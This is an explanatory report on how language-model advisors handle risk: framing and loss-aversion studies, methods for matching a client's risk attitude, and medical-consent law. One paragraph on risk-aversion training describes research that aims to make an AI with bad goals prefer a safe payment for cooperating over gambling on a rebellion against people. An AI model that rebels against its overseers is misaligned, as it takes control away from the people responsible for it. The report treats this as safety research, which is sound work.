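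Opus 5 is less consistent but would serve this client better. When it chooses for a person, it takes a sure 8 tokens about half the time and usually takes a sure 9. It would be the worse advisor for a risk-neutral client, who would get 2 fewer tokens on average each time it recommended a sure 8. Which model is better calibrated to risk therefore depends on the client.

The same problem arises with larger sums. An advisor that always picks the option with the higher average payoff will recommend the profit share to the owner of the engineering firm, even if the owner's risk tolerance is only $50,000 and the fixed fee is the better choice. Rewording the question would produce the same recommendation and might give the owner false confidence in it.

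Consistency is still valuable, because a client can correct for a bias that never changes. If a client knows that a model ranks options by their averages, they can read its recommendation as the option with the highest average, then decide how much they would give up to avoid the risk. Correcting Opus 5 is harder, because its answer combines the averages with a guess about people and an effect of word order. The client can make either correction only if they know how the model chooses.

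Most of the newest models also switch abruptly from refusing a sure amount to accepting it. In the token test, GPT-5.6 Sol is as certain to refuse a sure 9 as a sure 5, though only the first choice is close. A human advisor who was torn might say so, or give different answers on different days. Asking such a model again won't reveal that a slightly more cautious person would choose differently.

None of these tests covers small chances of extreme outcomes, the kind of risk that worries cautious clients most. Every gamble in the benchmark had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues say later work should fill this gap. Thoma's Treatment 2 carries such a risk, and an advisor that compares averages would recommend it even to the cautious patient. To find out whether a model would do better, a researcher has to keep the odds and outcomes fixed, change what the model knows about the patient, and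 see whether the recommendation changes.

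## Whether models show the biases described by prospect theory

Researchers have tested language models for three biases that prospect theory describes: framing (sensitivity to whether outcomes are worded as gains or losses), loss aversion, and distorted weighting of probabilities. A model that chooses consistently between even-odds bets could still give different advice when a doctor reports deaths instead of survivors, or says "unlikely" instead of "10%".

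Early studies disagreed about whether models choose rationally or as people do. Binz and Schulz (2023) found that the wording of classic problems affected GPT-3's choices. Jia and colleagues (2024) fitted prospect theory's parameters to the choices of several models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) lists that paper and one by Ross and colleagues among the conflicting accounts. The models in these early studies are long obsolete. Later work found a sharp difference between models that reason before they answer and models that don't, so no single answer was likely to hold for all models.

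### Counting survivors or counting deaths

Suppose a health official asks an advisor about Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic problem, in which 600 lives are at stake. The official can describe the two programmes by counting survivors or deaths.

| Wording | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 200 people are saved for certain | A 1-in-3 chance that all 600 are saved, otherwise nobody |
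| Deaths | 400 people die for certain | A 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 |

Programme B saves 200 people on average, so a risk-neutral official has no preference between it and A. For a cautious official with r(p) = p², B is as good as saving 67 people for certain, so A is better. For a bold official with r(p) = √p, B is as good as saving 346 for certain, so B is better. An advisor could therefore be right to recommend either programme, depending on the official, but it should recommend the same one to a given official under both wordings.

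Someone with the median parameters from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study would choose differently depending on whether they counted survivors or deaths. If they count survivors, B is as good as saving 174 people for certain, which is worse than A's 200, so they choose A. If they count deaths, B is as bad as 313 certain deaths, which is better than A's 400, so they choose B.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models this choice and three like it, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each scenario had two versions, one describing what would be saved and the other what would be lost. The models had to answer without reasoning first. In some runs they could also read up to four cards with details such as the cost or the worst case.

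| Model | Chose the sure option, "saved" wording | Chose the sure option, "lost" wording | Gap in points | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Without the cards, every model gambled far more under the "lost" wording. The cards reduced this gap in five of the six models. But most of the cards counted against the gamble, which gave the models a separate reason to choose the sure option, so the result doesn't show that extra information removes the bias.

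The two wordings of the outbreak may also differ slightly in meaning. "200 people are saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites work by David Mandel in which the classic effect in people largely disappeared after allowing for such readings.

Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 people a set of new gambles. The wording of the gambles hardly affected leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1 more than it affected people. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference. The reasoning models mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, which is the same however the gamble is worded. However, the test used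 only three basic pairs of gambles.

### The same choice in words and in symbols

In an August 2025 experiment, Payne found framing effects in reasoning models. He tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning) on seven invented scenarios. Each scenario offered a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points, so all three options were worth 0.5 on average. The points stood for things like market share or territory. Each scenario had two versions, one about making gains and one about preventing or reversing losses.

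| Scenario | Chose the sure option, gain version | Chose the sure option, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

Prospect theory predicts a lower figure in the loss version. The first four scenarios fit this prediction, the merger and the trade route show little effect, and the career change shows the opposite effect.

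Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choice in mathematical notation, with no story. o3 rated the options equally good in all 200 runs, and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200. When Payne required them to pick one, both chose the sure option every time, in both the gain and loss versions. Payne concludes that these models reason perfectly in symbols and that the bias comes from language.

The mathematical test can't establish this, because its prompt determined the answer. Payne defined the value of a change Δ as V(Δ) = Δ and asked for the option with the highest expected value. That amounts to telling the model to be risk-neutral, and a risk-neutral chooser must be indifferent between these options. The stories contained no such instruction. To isolate the effect of language, Payne would have had to add the instruction to the stories or remove it from the mathematical test.

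In some of the stories, the facts also differed between the gain and loss versions. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left, so even a small sure lead could win the title. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind and slowing the opponent down achieves nothing, so a coach who attacks only in that version isn't biased. Similarly, someone whose industry is laying people off has good reason to take a guaranteed job. The maritime crisis and the border dispute are better evidence of framing, because a rival state has occupied the same territory in both versions and the main change is whether the situation is presented as a threat or an opportunity.

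Payne's results show that context strongly affects these models' choices, though some of that influence is reasonable. They may also be compatible with Ge and colleagues' finding about reasoning models, because a model that compares averages has a clear answer only when one option's average is higher. In Payne's scenarios all the averages are equal, so the story around the options can determine the choice. If so, clients have most reason to worry about wording when the options have similar averages.

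### Loss aversion

To test for loss aversion, researchers offer a model a series of coin-flip bets, each with one amount to win and another to lose, and record which bets it accepts. They then estimate λ, the weight of a dollar lost relative to a dollar gained. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for people was 2.25.

Recent models show little loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) estimated the loss-aversion coefficient λ from choices over gains and losses of up to £12, and found values from 0.88 to 1.59 in nine models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any loss aversion in Qwen3-4B, a small model, when it reasoned first. But when a prompt told the model to feel fear, it refused every coin flip, however good the odds.

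It isn't clear how far this departs from human behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, cite three analyses of experiments on people, which found average λ values of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The 1.07 comes from a reanalysis of the data behind the 1.96, restricted to gambles with gains and losses of equal size. If 1.07 is right, a model with a λ close to 1 resembles most people.

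In their October 2026 study, Marks and Vollberg also asked models to rate how each outcome would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When the models rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £6 to £12 the maximum score but rated losses of the same size at about −25. This tendency to rate gains more strongly mostly disappeared when two of the models rated all the amounts together.

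An advisor that relied on the separate ratings would recommend too many gambles, because it would understate how painful losses are. In practice, the models' choices didn't follow their ratings, which didn't reliably predict choices better than the sums of money did. The models were also rating their own supposed feelings, and might have rated a client's differently. Still, a model's remark that a loss "wouldn't feel too bad" is poor evidence of how the client would feel or what the model will recommend.

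### When the odds are records or words

The third component, probability weighting, also seems weak in reasoning models. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B choices between sure sums and gambles with various odds, and found that it weighted outcomes nearly in proportion to their stated probabilities. In the same experiment, prompting the model to feel fear made it treat even likely gains as improbable.

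But clients rarely have exact odds. Sometimes they have a record of past results, such as the outcomes of a surgeon's last 20 operations. Ge and colleagues tested models in a similar situation by replacing the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Leading reasoning models still mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, but conversational models did so much less often than when they were given the odds.

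More often, clients can describe a probability only in words. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) matched 14 such phrases to percentages for each of seven models. The study offered each model a choice between, for example, a 45% chance of $100 and being "likely" to win $100, and varied the percentage until the model chose each option equally often. The column for people comes from an earlier study.

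| Phrase | People | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| highly likely | 90% | 95% | 71% | 61% |
| likely | 80% | 65% | 50% | 46% |
| possible | 60% | 55% | 4% | 4% |
| unlikely | 25% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| very unlikely | 10% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The models largely agree with people about the order of the phrases but not about their values. A figure below 5% means that the model usually preferred a 5% chance, the lowest offered, to the phrase.

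The interpretation of a word like "unlikely" could change a treatment recommendation. Suppose a surgeon has told the patient that the bad outcome of Treatment 2, a loss of 18 years, is "unlikely". If that means 25%, the expected loss is 4.5 years, and a risk-neutral patient should choose Treatment 1, with its certain loss of 2 years. If it means 3%, the expected loss is about half a year, and Treatment 2 is better. The advisor should ask for a number. If nobody has one, it can say that Treatment 2 is better on average only if the risk is below about 11%.

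However, the values in the table may not carry over to medical risks. A model could choose a known 5% chance of winning over a "possible" win because it tends to avoid vague odds, whatever probability it assigns to "possible". Tak and colleagues found a strong tendency to avoid vague odds in Qwen3-4B. When the possible outcome is a loss, this tendency would make the model less likely to choose the vague option, while treating "unlikely" as 3% would make it more likely to do so.

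### Whether a fitted curve is a stable preference

Wang and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the models' choices between 35 pairs of lotteries, first with numerical odds and then with phrases instead of numbers. The fits were poor. Two of the seven models failed the researchers' minimum standard, and the estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 4.00, the lowest and highest values the method allowed. The researchers also turned off reasoning in the open models and told the other two not to calculate expected values, so the results don't show how these models perform at their best.

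Replacing the odds with words changed the estimates for the five open models, the only ones for which the paper reports these changes. When only the riskier lottery in each pair used words, λ rose from 0.57 to 2.26 for Mistral 7B and from 1.21 to 2.01 for Qwen2.5-32B. For Mistral, a λ of 0.57 means its choices give losses less weight than gains, while 2.26 means strong loss aversion.

Some of this shift may come from a poor match between the words and the odds they replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10% and "almost certain" replaced 90%, although the model had valued "somewhat likely" at 46%. The researchers rescaled the model's values for the two phrases to add up to 100%, which gave odds of 32% and 68%. They used these odds in the new fit, but the model was now facing a very different lottery.

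The match was much closer for Qwen2.5-14B, at 11% and 89%, but its estimates still changed. Its fitted curve weights a 10% chance as 12% when both lotteries use numbers and as 2% when both use words. This is better evidence that wording matters, although prospect theory fit this model's original choices too poorly to meet the researchers' standard.

Even with good data, estimates of bias can depend heavily on which version of prospect theory is fitted. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions to the choices of the same 360 people. On a probability-weighting scale where 1 means no distortion, the estimate for people was 0.79 in the first version and 0.13 in the second, though both fitted about equally well. The first version also gave people almost the same risk preference and probability weighting as GPT-5.1, although their choices were very different. Ge and colleagues advise against treating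 such parameters as precise estimates.

The developer of an AI advisor therefore shouldn't quote a single λ as the model's attitude to losses. A fitted curve is useful if it predicts the model's choices on new problems, including ones with different wording, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that many curves wouldn't.

### Whether models have memorized the answers

The epidemic problem appears in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce the usual human answer from memory. Chandramouli and Gernand's results may be an example. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read the cards, they chose the sure option at least 96% of the time in every scenario except the outbreak that counted deaths, where they chose it 73% and 66% of the time, respectively. The models may have been reproducing the remembered answer or responding to the mention of deaths, but the researchers didn't test which.

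Memory of that one problem can't fully explain the gap, because without the cards the gap also appeared in scenarios about money, equipment and land. But all four scenarios had 600 units at stake and a sure option that kept a third of them, so a model could have recognized the pattern. Ge and colleagues used new numbers, and Payne used new stories with three options. Payne argues that a model repeating a memorized rule, such as "gamble more when losing", would have shown similar effects in every scenario. This is evidence against a crude rule, but the models could still have learned more varied patterns from text.

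Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether models can learn a bias from research about it. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B summaries of three analyses of loss aversion and then offered them coin flips. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more loss-averse the model became, even when the paper described loss aversion as a bias. The prompt restricted the models to the information provided, so they may simply have been following instructions. Even so, an AI advisor that searches for sources could find an article about investors' mistakes and repeat them.

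Memorization can also hide a bias. A model that recognizes a famous test may give the answer that textbooks call rational, yet still be swayed by wording in an ordinary consultation. In one of Payne's mathematical runs, o3 referred to the "prospect-theory" value function, although the prompt hadn't named the theory. Passing the epidemic problem is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle a client's decision consistently. Problems that resemble real requests and appear in no textbook are a better test.

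### From a model's own choices to its advice

Most of these experiments asked what the model itself would choose. Zhang and colleagues instead tested the advice models give, using 240 decisions that described each probability as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. Loss wording makes models gamble more in the epidemic problem, but here the failure wording made them more reluctant to recommend the risky action. Of the 2,153 recommendations that changed, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain".

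A difference between the tasks could explain this. The epidemic problem describes both options as losses, so the sure option sounds bad too. In the advice test, the failure wording draws attention to what could go wrong with a single proposed action. A client who asks "should I have this operation?" is closer to the advice test, so someone who knew only how a model answered the epidemic problem could expect the wrong bias in its advice.

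The effect in advice was strongest when success was unlikely. On a five-point scale, the failure wording raised the models' ratings of the risk by an average of 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%.

Stating both probabilities in a question, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, can reduce the problem. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote questions this way for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of recommendations that changed with the wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when a model answered an identical question twice. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves and ignore the wording reduced the share only to 22.8%. Software that passes a client's question to a model could add the missing probability automatically.

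## Conveying a user's risk attitude to a model

Even if the wording of the odds doesn't affect a model's advice, the advice reflects the model's own attitude to risk unless the model has information about the client's. Clients can describe their attitude or show it through past choices, or the model can estimate it from facts such as their age and nationality. Developers can also adjust the model to match the client's attitude by training it further (fine-tuning) or by altering its internal activity while it answers (steering).

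| Method | What goes in | What changes | How researchers measure success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | The client's own words | The prompt | Correct predictions of the client's later choices |
| Past choices | A list of the client's decisions | The prompt | Correct predictions of the client's later choices |
| Demographic inference | Age, gender, education, income, city | The prompt | Similar caution to real people with those traits |
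| Fine-tuning | Choices that follow a target formula, or a written character | The model's weights | New choices that follow the target |
| Steering | A pattern added to internal activity | The activity during each answer | A shift towards more or less risk |

Only the first two tests show whether a model has learned what a particular client wants.

### Past choices against written instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared those two methods on 267 American adults. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing and knew the AI's decisions might determine their bonus. Two of the 13 choices were easy, five were hard, and six tested for reversals like those in the Allais choices.

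One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then received a person's 13 choices, and another received the person's instructions. Both predicted which lottery the person would choose in each of 13 new pairs. The people also chose from the new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use their answers to grade the AI.

| What the prediction was based on | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
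| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| Two hard or two Allais-type choices | About 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Giving Claude a person's past choices produced about one more correct prediction in every 33 than giving it instructions. This difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). With no information about the person, Claude predicted correctly 65% of the time. Instructions eliminated about a sixth of its errors, and past choices eliminated about a quarter.

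Instructions did worse mainly because people struggled to write them. Their instructions averaged 239 characters and often used words like "highest" and "chance", while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 and more often mentioned expected value. Claude's descriptions did almost as well as the choices, so a written description can convey most of the information in the choices. An advisor could therefore ask a client a few hard questions, write a description from the answers, and let the client correct it. Accuracy also depends on the quality of the description. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4, it was 71% accurate with its own descriptions and 74% accurate with Claude's.

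Past choices worked better than instructions for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two methods tied for the rest. When people had to pick one method for the AI to use, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. This result may understate people's ability to pick the better method, because the two differed by only one or two questions out of 13 on average, and luck could easily decide which came out ahead. But people also greatly overestimated the difference between the methods, so a client's confidence in their own instructions is a poor reason to rely on them.

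### What one wrong prediction in four can cost

Claude's predictions from past choices were wrong 26% of the time overall, 1% on easy questions and 31% on hard ones. The economic model did no better overall, so a more capable AI might not help much. People may also choose differently from day to day when two options are close, which limits how well anyone can predict their choices.

A percentage of correct predictions counts every error equally, although some errors matter far more than others. Suppose an advisor is 74% sure that Thoma's patient is risk-neutral, and otherwise thinks the patient is the cautious one who would give up 3 years to avoid Treatment 2. If the advisor follows the likelier guess and recommends Treatment 2, a risk-neutral patient gains 0.2 years on average, while a cautious patient loses the equivalent of a full year (3 instead of 2). On average, this comes to

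0.74 × 0.2 − 0.26 × 1 = −0.11 years

The advisor should therefore recommend Treatment 1 if it can't ask, even though the patient would probably choose Treatment 2. Treatment 2 becomes the better recommendation only if the advisor is at least 83% sure that the patient is risk-neutral. If it can ask, one question is enough to give each type of patient the right treatment, which is worth an average of 0.15 years of life (nearly eight weeks) more than giving everyone Treatment 1.

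An agent that acts without asking makes repeated errors. If each of its predictions independently had a 74% chance of being right, it would match the client on four decisions in a row only 30% of the time.

### Fine-tuning to a target

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared prompts, examples and fine-tuning as ways to change the risk attitudes of six small open models. Prompts changed them in the intended direction. On a financial questionnaire where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 26 by default, 42 when told to be aggressive and 15 when told to be cautious. But "be cautious" doesn't specify how cautious, and a client with a risk tolerance of $50,000 needs different advice from one with a tolerance of $200,000.

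The researchers then used formulas, such as logarithmic utility, to generate choices for the models to imitate. Putting up to 40 of these examples in the prompt didn't help, whereas Ellis and Huang found that two of a person's choices improved Claude's predictions. The most likely explanation is that Claude Opus 4.5 is far more capable than those models and could reason before answering. If so, the negative result is weak evidence about the models people now consult.

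Fine-tuning on the generated choices worked much better. The most successful method, direct preference optimization, trains a model to favour the right answer over the wrong one. After this training, the models' choices on new lotteries matched the target formula's 85–98% of the time. The six formulas tested included a risk-seeking one and a version of prospect theory. These figures are higher than Ellis and Huang's 74%, but following a formula that generated plenty of training examples is easier than predicting a person's behaviour from 13 choices.

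Buchanan and Foster set the degree of caution more precisely. They chose a target value for β, the measure of caution in their portfolio formula, and calculated how strongly a client with that β should prefer one portfolio to another. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B until the gap between its internal scores for the answers "A" and "B" matched

κ × (V_A − V_B)

where V is the value of each portfolio under the target β and κ sets how decisively the model chooses. Other parts of the training penalized it for favouring whichever portfolio came first.

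The last column of the table shows the return that a portfolio with a 30% standard deviation would need for each version to switch to it from one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation.

| Version of the model | Target β | Measured β | Return needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | None | 0.0091 | 13.8% |
| Nearly risk-neutral | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 5.1% |
| Moderately cautious | 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 8.9% |

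Both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals implied by Buchanan and Foster's standard errors for the measured values, although they state that both lie inside. The misses hardly matter in practice, since hitting the second target exactly would lower the required return only from 8.9% to 8.8%. The models also became much more decisive. When one portfolio was worth five percentage points more, the new versions would choose it at least 97% of the time, up from 55%.

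The test used new pairs of portfolios but the same kind of question. Rewording alone had nearly removed the original model's caution, so a developer should check that a fine-tuned risk attitude persists when questions are reworded.

Fine-tuning a separate model for every client would be impractical. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explores training a single model that takes the desired risk level as an input, including levels it didn't see in training. A similar design could let one advisor serve clients with different risk attitudes.

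### Steering, and the danger of changing the forecast

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) changed the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B without changing its weights. They first had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. Each gamble it chose was then paired with a new random one, so the gambles it kept choosing showed its preferences. They then recorded the model's activity as it judged how appealing each gamble was, and found the pattern of activity that best predicted those preferences. Adding this pattern while the model answered made it choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious.

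This steering worked on four standard gambles, which covered likely and unlikely gains and losses. A simpler pattern, based on the difference between words like "danger" and words like "safety", had little effect. The steering strength ranged from −900 to +900, but these numbers have no meaning for a client, so someone would still have to find the setting that reproduced a client's choices. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

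Steering also changed how the model assessed the danger of 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping and heavy drinking. When the researchers steered it towards risk, it more often played down the danger with phrases like "slightly risky". Similarly, of the models Wang and colleagues fine-tuned, the most risk-seeking gave the lowest danger ratings.

This is a serious problem for an advisor, because a bold client wants it to recommend taking a 10% risk when the benefit justifies it, but not to call the risk small or report it as 5%. A rating of how risky something seems isn't a probability, so these results don't prove that the models' forecasts changed. But anyone who adjusts a model's attitude to risk should check its probabilities before and after. Zhu and colleagues found that danger ratings were easiest to change in earlier layers of the model and choices in later ones, so it may be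 possible to change a model's choices without changing how it rates the danger.

### From lotteries to real decisions

Wang and colleagues trained their models on lotteries and then gave them a questionnaire about financial, health, ethical, social and recreational risks. The models' attitudes to financial risk changed much more than their attitudes to the other four. An advisor trained this way might match a bold client's risk attitude on investments but keep its default attitude on medical decisions.

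Completely transferring a client's risk attitude from one area to another wouldn't necessarily be better, because people's attitudes differ between areas. A client who invests boldly may be very cautious about surgery. The advisor therefore needs evidence of the client's attitude to the kind of decision at hand, which choices between lotteries may not provide.

Two other studies tested transfer for a different purpose. The hope is that an AI with bad goals, if it were cautious enough about its own resources, would accept a modest, safe payment for cooperating with people instead of gambling on a rebellion. Both studies used exponential utility with a risk tolerance of $100. That setting would be absurd for a client, because it makes an even chance of $1 million or nothing worth only $69.

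Kristina Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on low-stakes choices and tested them on astronomically large sums. With the two best methods, the main model chose the safe option 65–67% of the time, up from about 2%, but it still went against its training about a third of the time. The researchers conclude that such training isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

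*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) started from a written description instead of example choices. The description contained 8 to 13 statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and the utility formula. A copy of the model that could see the description graded another copy's answers to open-ended questions, until the second copy behaved as if it had the description too. Statements about the model's character worked better than rules for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

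All four models could follow the description when it was in the prompt, but training instilled it much better in the two Gemma models than in the two Qwen models. In the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to choices about computing time but only weakly to choices about lives and a user's money. Choices about a user's money are the closest to an advisor's task. The weak transfer isn't surprising, since the description was about the model's own resources, and an advisor would need a description of the client.

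Models trained on example choices often put the entire budget into the gamble when they had to divide money freely instead of picking from a menu. The larger Gemma model, trained on the description, was too cautious on every question designed to be close. All four models trained on the description also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. If that carried over to advice, it could harm a client saving for retirement.

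### Guessing from nationality or gender

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of particular survey respondents and asked the models to choose between lotteries as those people would. The table compares the average risk aversion of the real and simulated respondents, on a scale where 0 is risk-neutral and 1 is logarithmic utility.

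| City | Respondents | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o overestimated people's caution in every city. One of the Sydney lotteries offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5. Someone with the real average risk attitude would value this lottery the same as a guaranteed 7.3, but someone as cautious as GPT-4o estimated would value it the same as a guaranteed 1.7. o1-mini was less cautious than the real respondents in Hong Kong, although the paper's summary describes both models as more cautious than people.

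Describing the same people from Nanjing in Chinese instead of English also raised GPT-4o's estimate from 0.36 to 0.95, further from the true figure. A client could therefore receive more cautious advice just for writing in Chinese. Both models are obsolete, so current ones may not make errors of the same size, but developers should still test for them.

In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how models' caution varied with gender and with the role they were given. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite matched human behaviour in some respects but differed notably from it in others.

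Even perfect knowledge of group averages would be a poor basis for advising individuals. In a hypothetical case, 60% of women and 50% of men would choose the safer of two pensions. An advisor that recommends the safer one to every woman is wrong for 40% of them, who would retire with less money on average because of a preference they don't have. Knowing that a client is a man wouldn't help the advisor choose. Song and colleagues found that the simulated attitudes were distributed similarly in every city, while the shape of the real distribution varied much more. The models seem to have applied a generic pattern of behavior, with some adjustment for demographics.

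Age and income still affect how large a loss a client can absorb. A retired client with few savings has a low risk capacity, whatever their attitude to risk. An advisor can use age and income to judge that capacity without assuming that the client is risk-averse. It can learn the client's attitude by asking a question or two, which was as informative as a full set of written instructions in Ellis and Huang's experiment.

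### Copying mistakes, and when to ask

An advisor that learns from past choices can also learn a client's mistakes. In some of Ellis and Huang's easy questions, one lottery was at least as good as the other in every respect. Anyone who picked the worse one had presumably misread the question, and an advisor shouldn't copy that. But Ellis and Huang count any prediction that differs from the person's choice as wrong, so their measure would penalize an AI that corrected the mistake.

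The Allais-type reversals are harder to judge. Three-quarters of the people made at least one, and each additional reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for predictions from instructions and 2.6 points for predictions from choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complex preferences, which are easier to show than to describe. Carelessness could also explain part of the pattern, since someone who answers at random will produce reversals and be hard to predict. Copying a client's choices respects what the client wants if the reversals reflect complex preferences, but it preserves noise if they reflect carelessness.

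Instructions can also mislead a model, because people may describe the investor they would like to be or leave out a fear they find embarrassing. When the researchers gave an AI both the choices and the instructions, and the two implied different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. The advice a client gets could therefore depend on which model they use, even if both have the same information. In a high-stakes decision, the advisor should ask the client to resolve the conflict.

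Like a human analyst, an AI advisor needs to ask about the user's risk attitude only when a plausible change in it would reverse the recommendation. Asking matters most when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. The best question is usually close to the actual decision, such as how many years Thoma's patient would give up to avoid Treatment 2.

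## Risk in medical and financial advice

Doctors and financial advisors are both expected to respect a client's attitude to risk. A doctor must tell the patient about the important risks and let the patient choose, while a financial advisor must find out how much risk suits the client before recommending an investment. In practice, human advice often reflects the advisor as well as the client, and language models tend to rely too heavily on a single answer from the client.

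### What a doctor must tell a patient

Informed consent means that a patient agrees to a treatment after learning what it involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. For decades, British courts let doctors decide which risks to mention, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion would have done the same. The UK Supreme Court changed this rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

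Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a summary of the case, explains that her doctor didn't mention this because most women who heard about it chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was against their interests. The complication occurred, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The doctor had the probability right, but she didn't tell her patients about the risk because she expected them to weigh it differently from her.

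The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about a treatment's material risks and the other sensible options. A risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's situation, or if the doctor knows or should know that it would matter to this particular patient. The probability of a risk doesn't determine on its own whether it is material. A 1% risk of permanent hoarseness could be decisive for a singer but trivial to another patient, so the doctor has to talk to the patient to find out. Bombarding the patient with technical information doesn't fulfil the duty.

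The *Montgomery* ruling covers what a doctor discloses, but not how the doctor weighs that information. A doctor who gives all the figures and then recommends whatever they would want for themselves can comply with the ruling and still give a cautious patient bold advice.

### Patients who disagree about the same figures

*Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer* (McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, 1978) showed that the best treatment can depend on a patient's attitude to risk. Doctors usually preferred surgery to radiotherapy because more patients were alive five years later, but the operation itself killed some patients. The researchers asked people with operable lung cancer to choose between gambles on how long they would live. Most were averse to risk and cared a great deal about surviving the next few years, so for some of them radiotherapy was the better treatment despite its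 lower five-year survival.

McNeil used these figures in a later study in 1982. They are far too old to guide treatment, but they show the conflict clearly.

| Patients alive, out of 100 | Just after treatment | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiotherapy | 100 | 77 | 22 |

If deaths are spread evenly between these dates, the average patient lives for about 2.8 of the next five years with surgery and 2.9 with radiotherapy. The whole advantage of surgery therefore comes after the fifth year. A patient who badly wants to see a child finish school next summer has good reason to refuse surgery, even if they accept all the numbers. The gambles can't show whether this patient dislikes risk or values the near future more, but the recommendation is the same either way.

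Doctors' own preferences are a poor substitute for asking patients what they prefer. *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves* (Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher, 2011) described two operations for colon cancer to American doctors. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the remaining 20% died, while with the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication such as a colostomy. Of the doctors who imagined being the patient, 38% chose the deadlier operation, but only 25% of those advising a patient recommended it.

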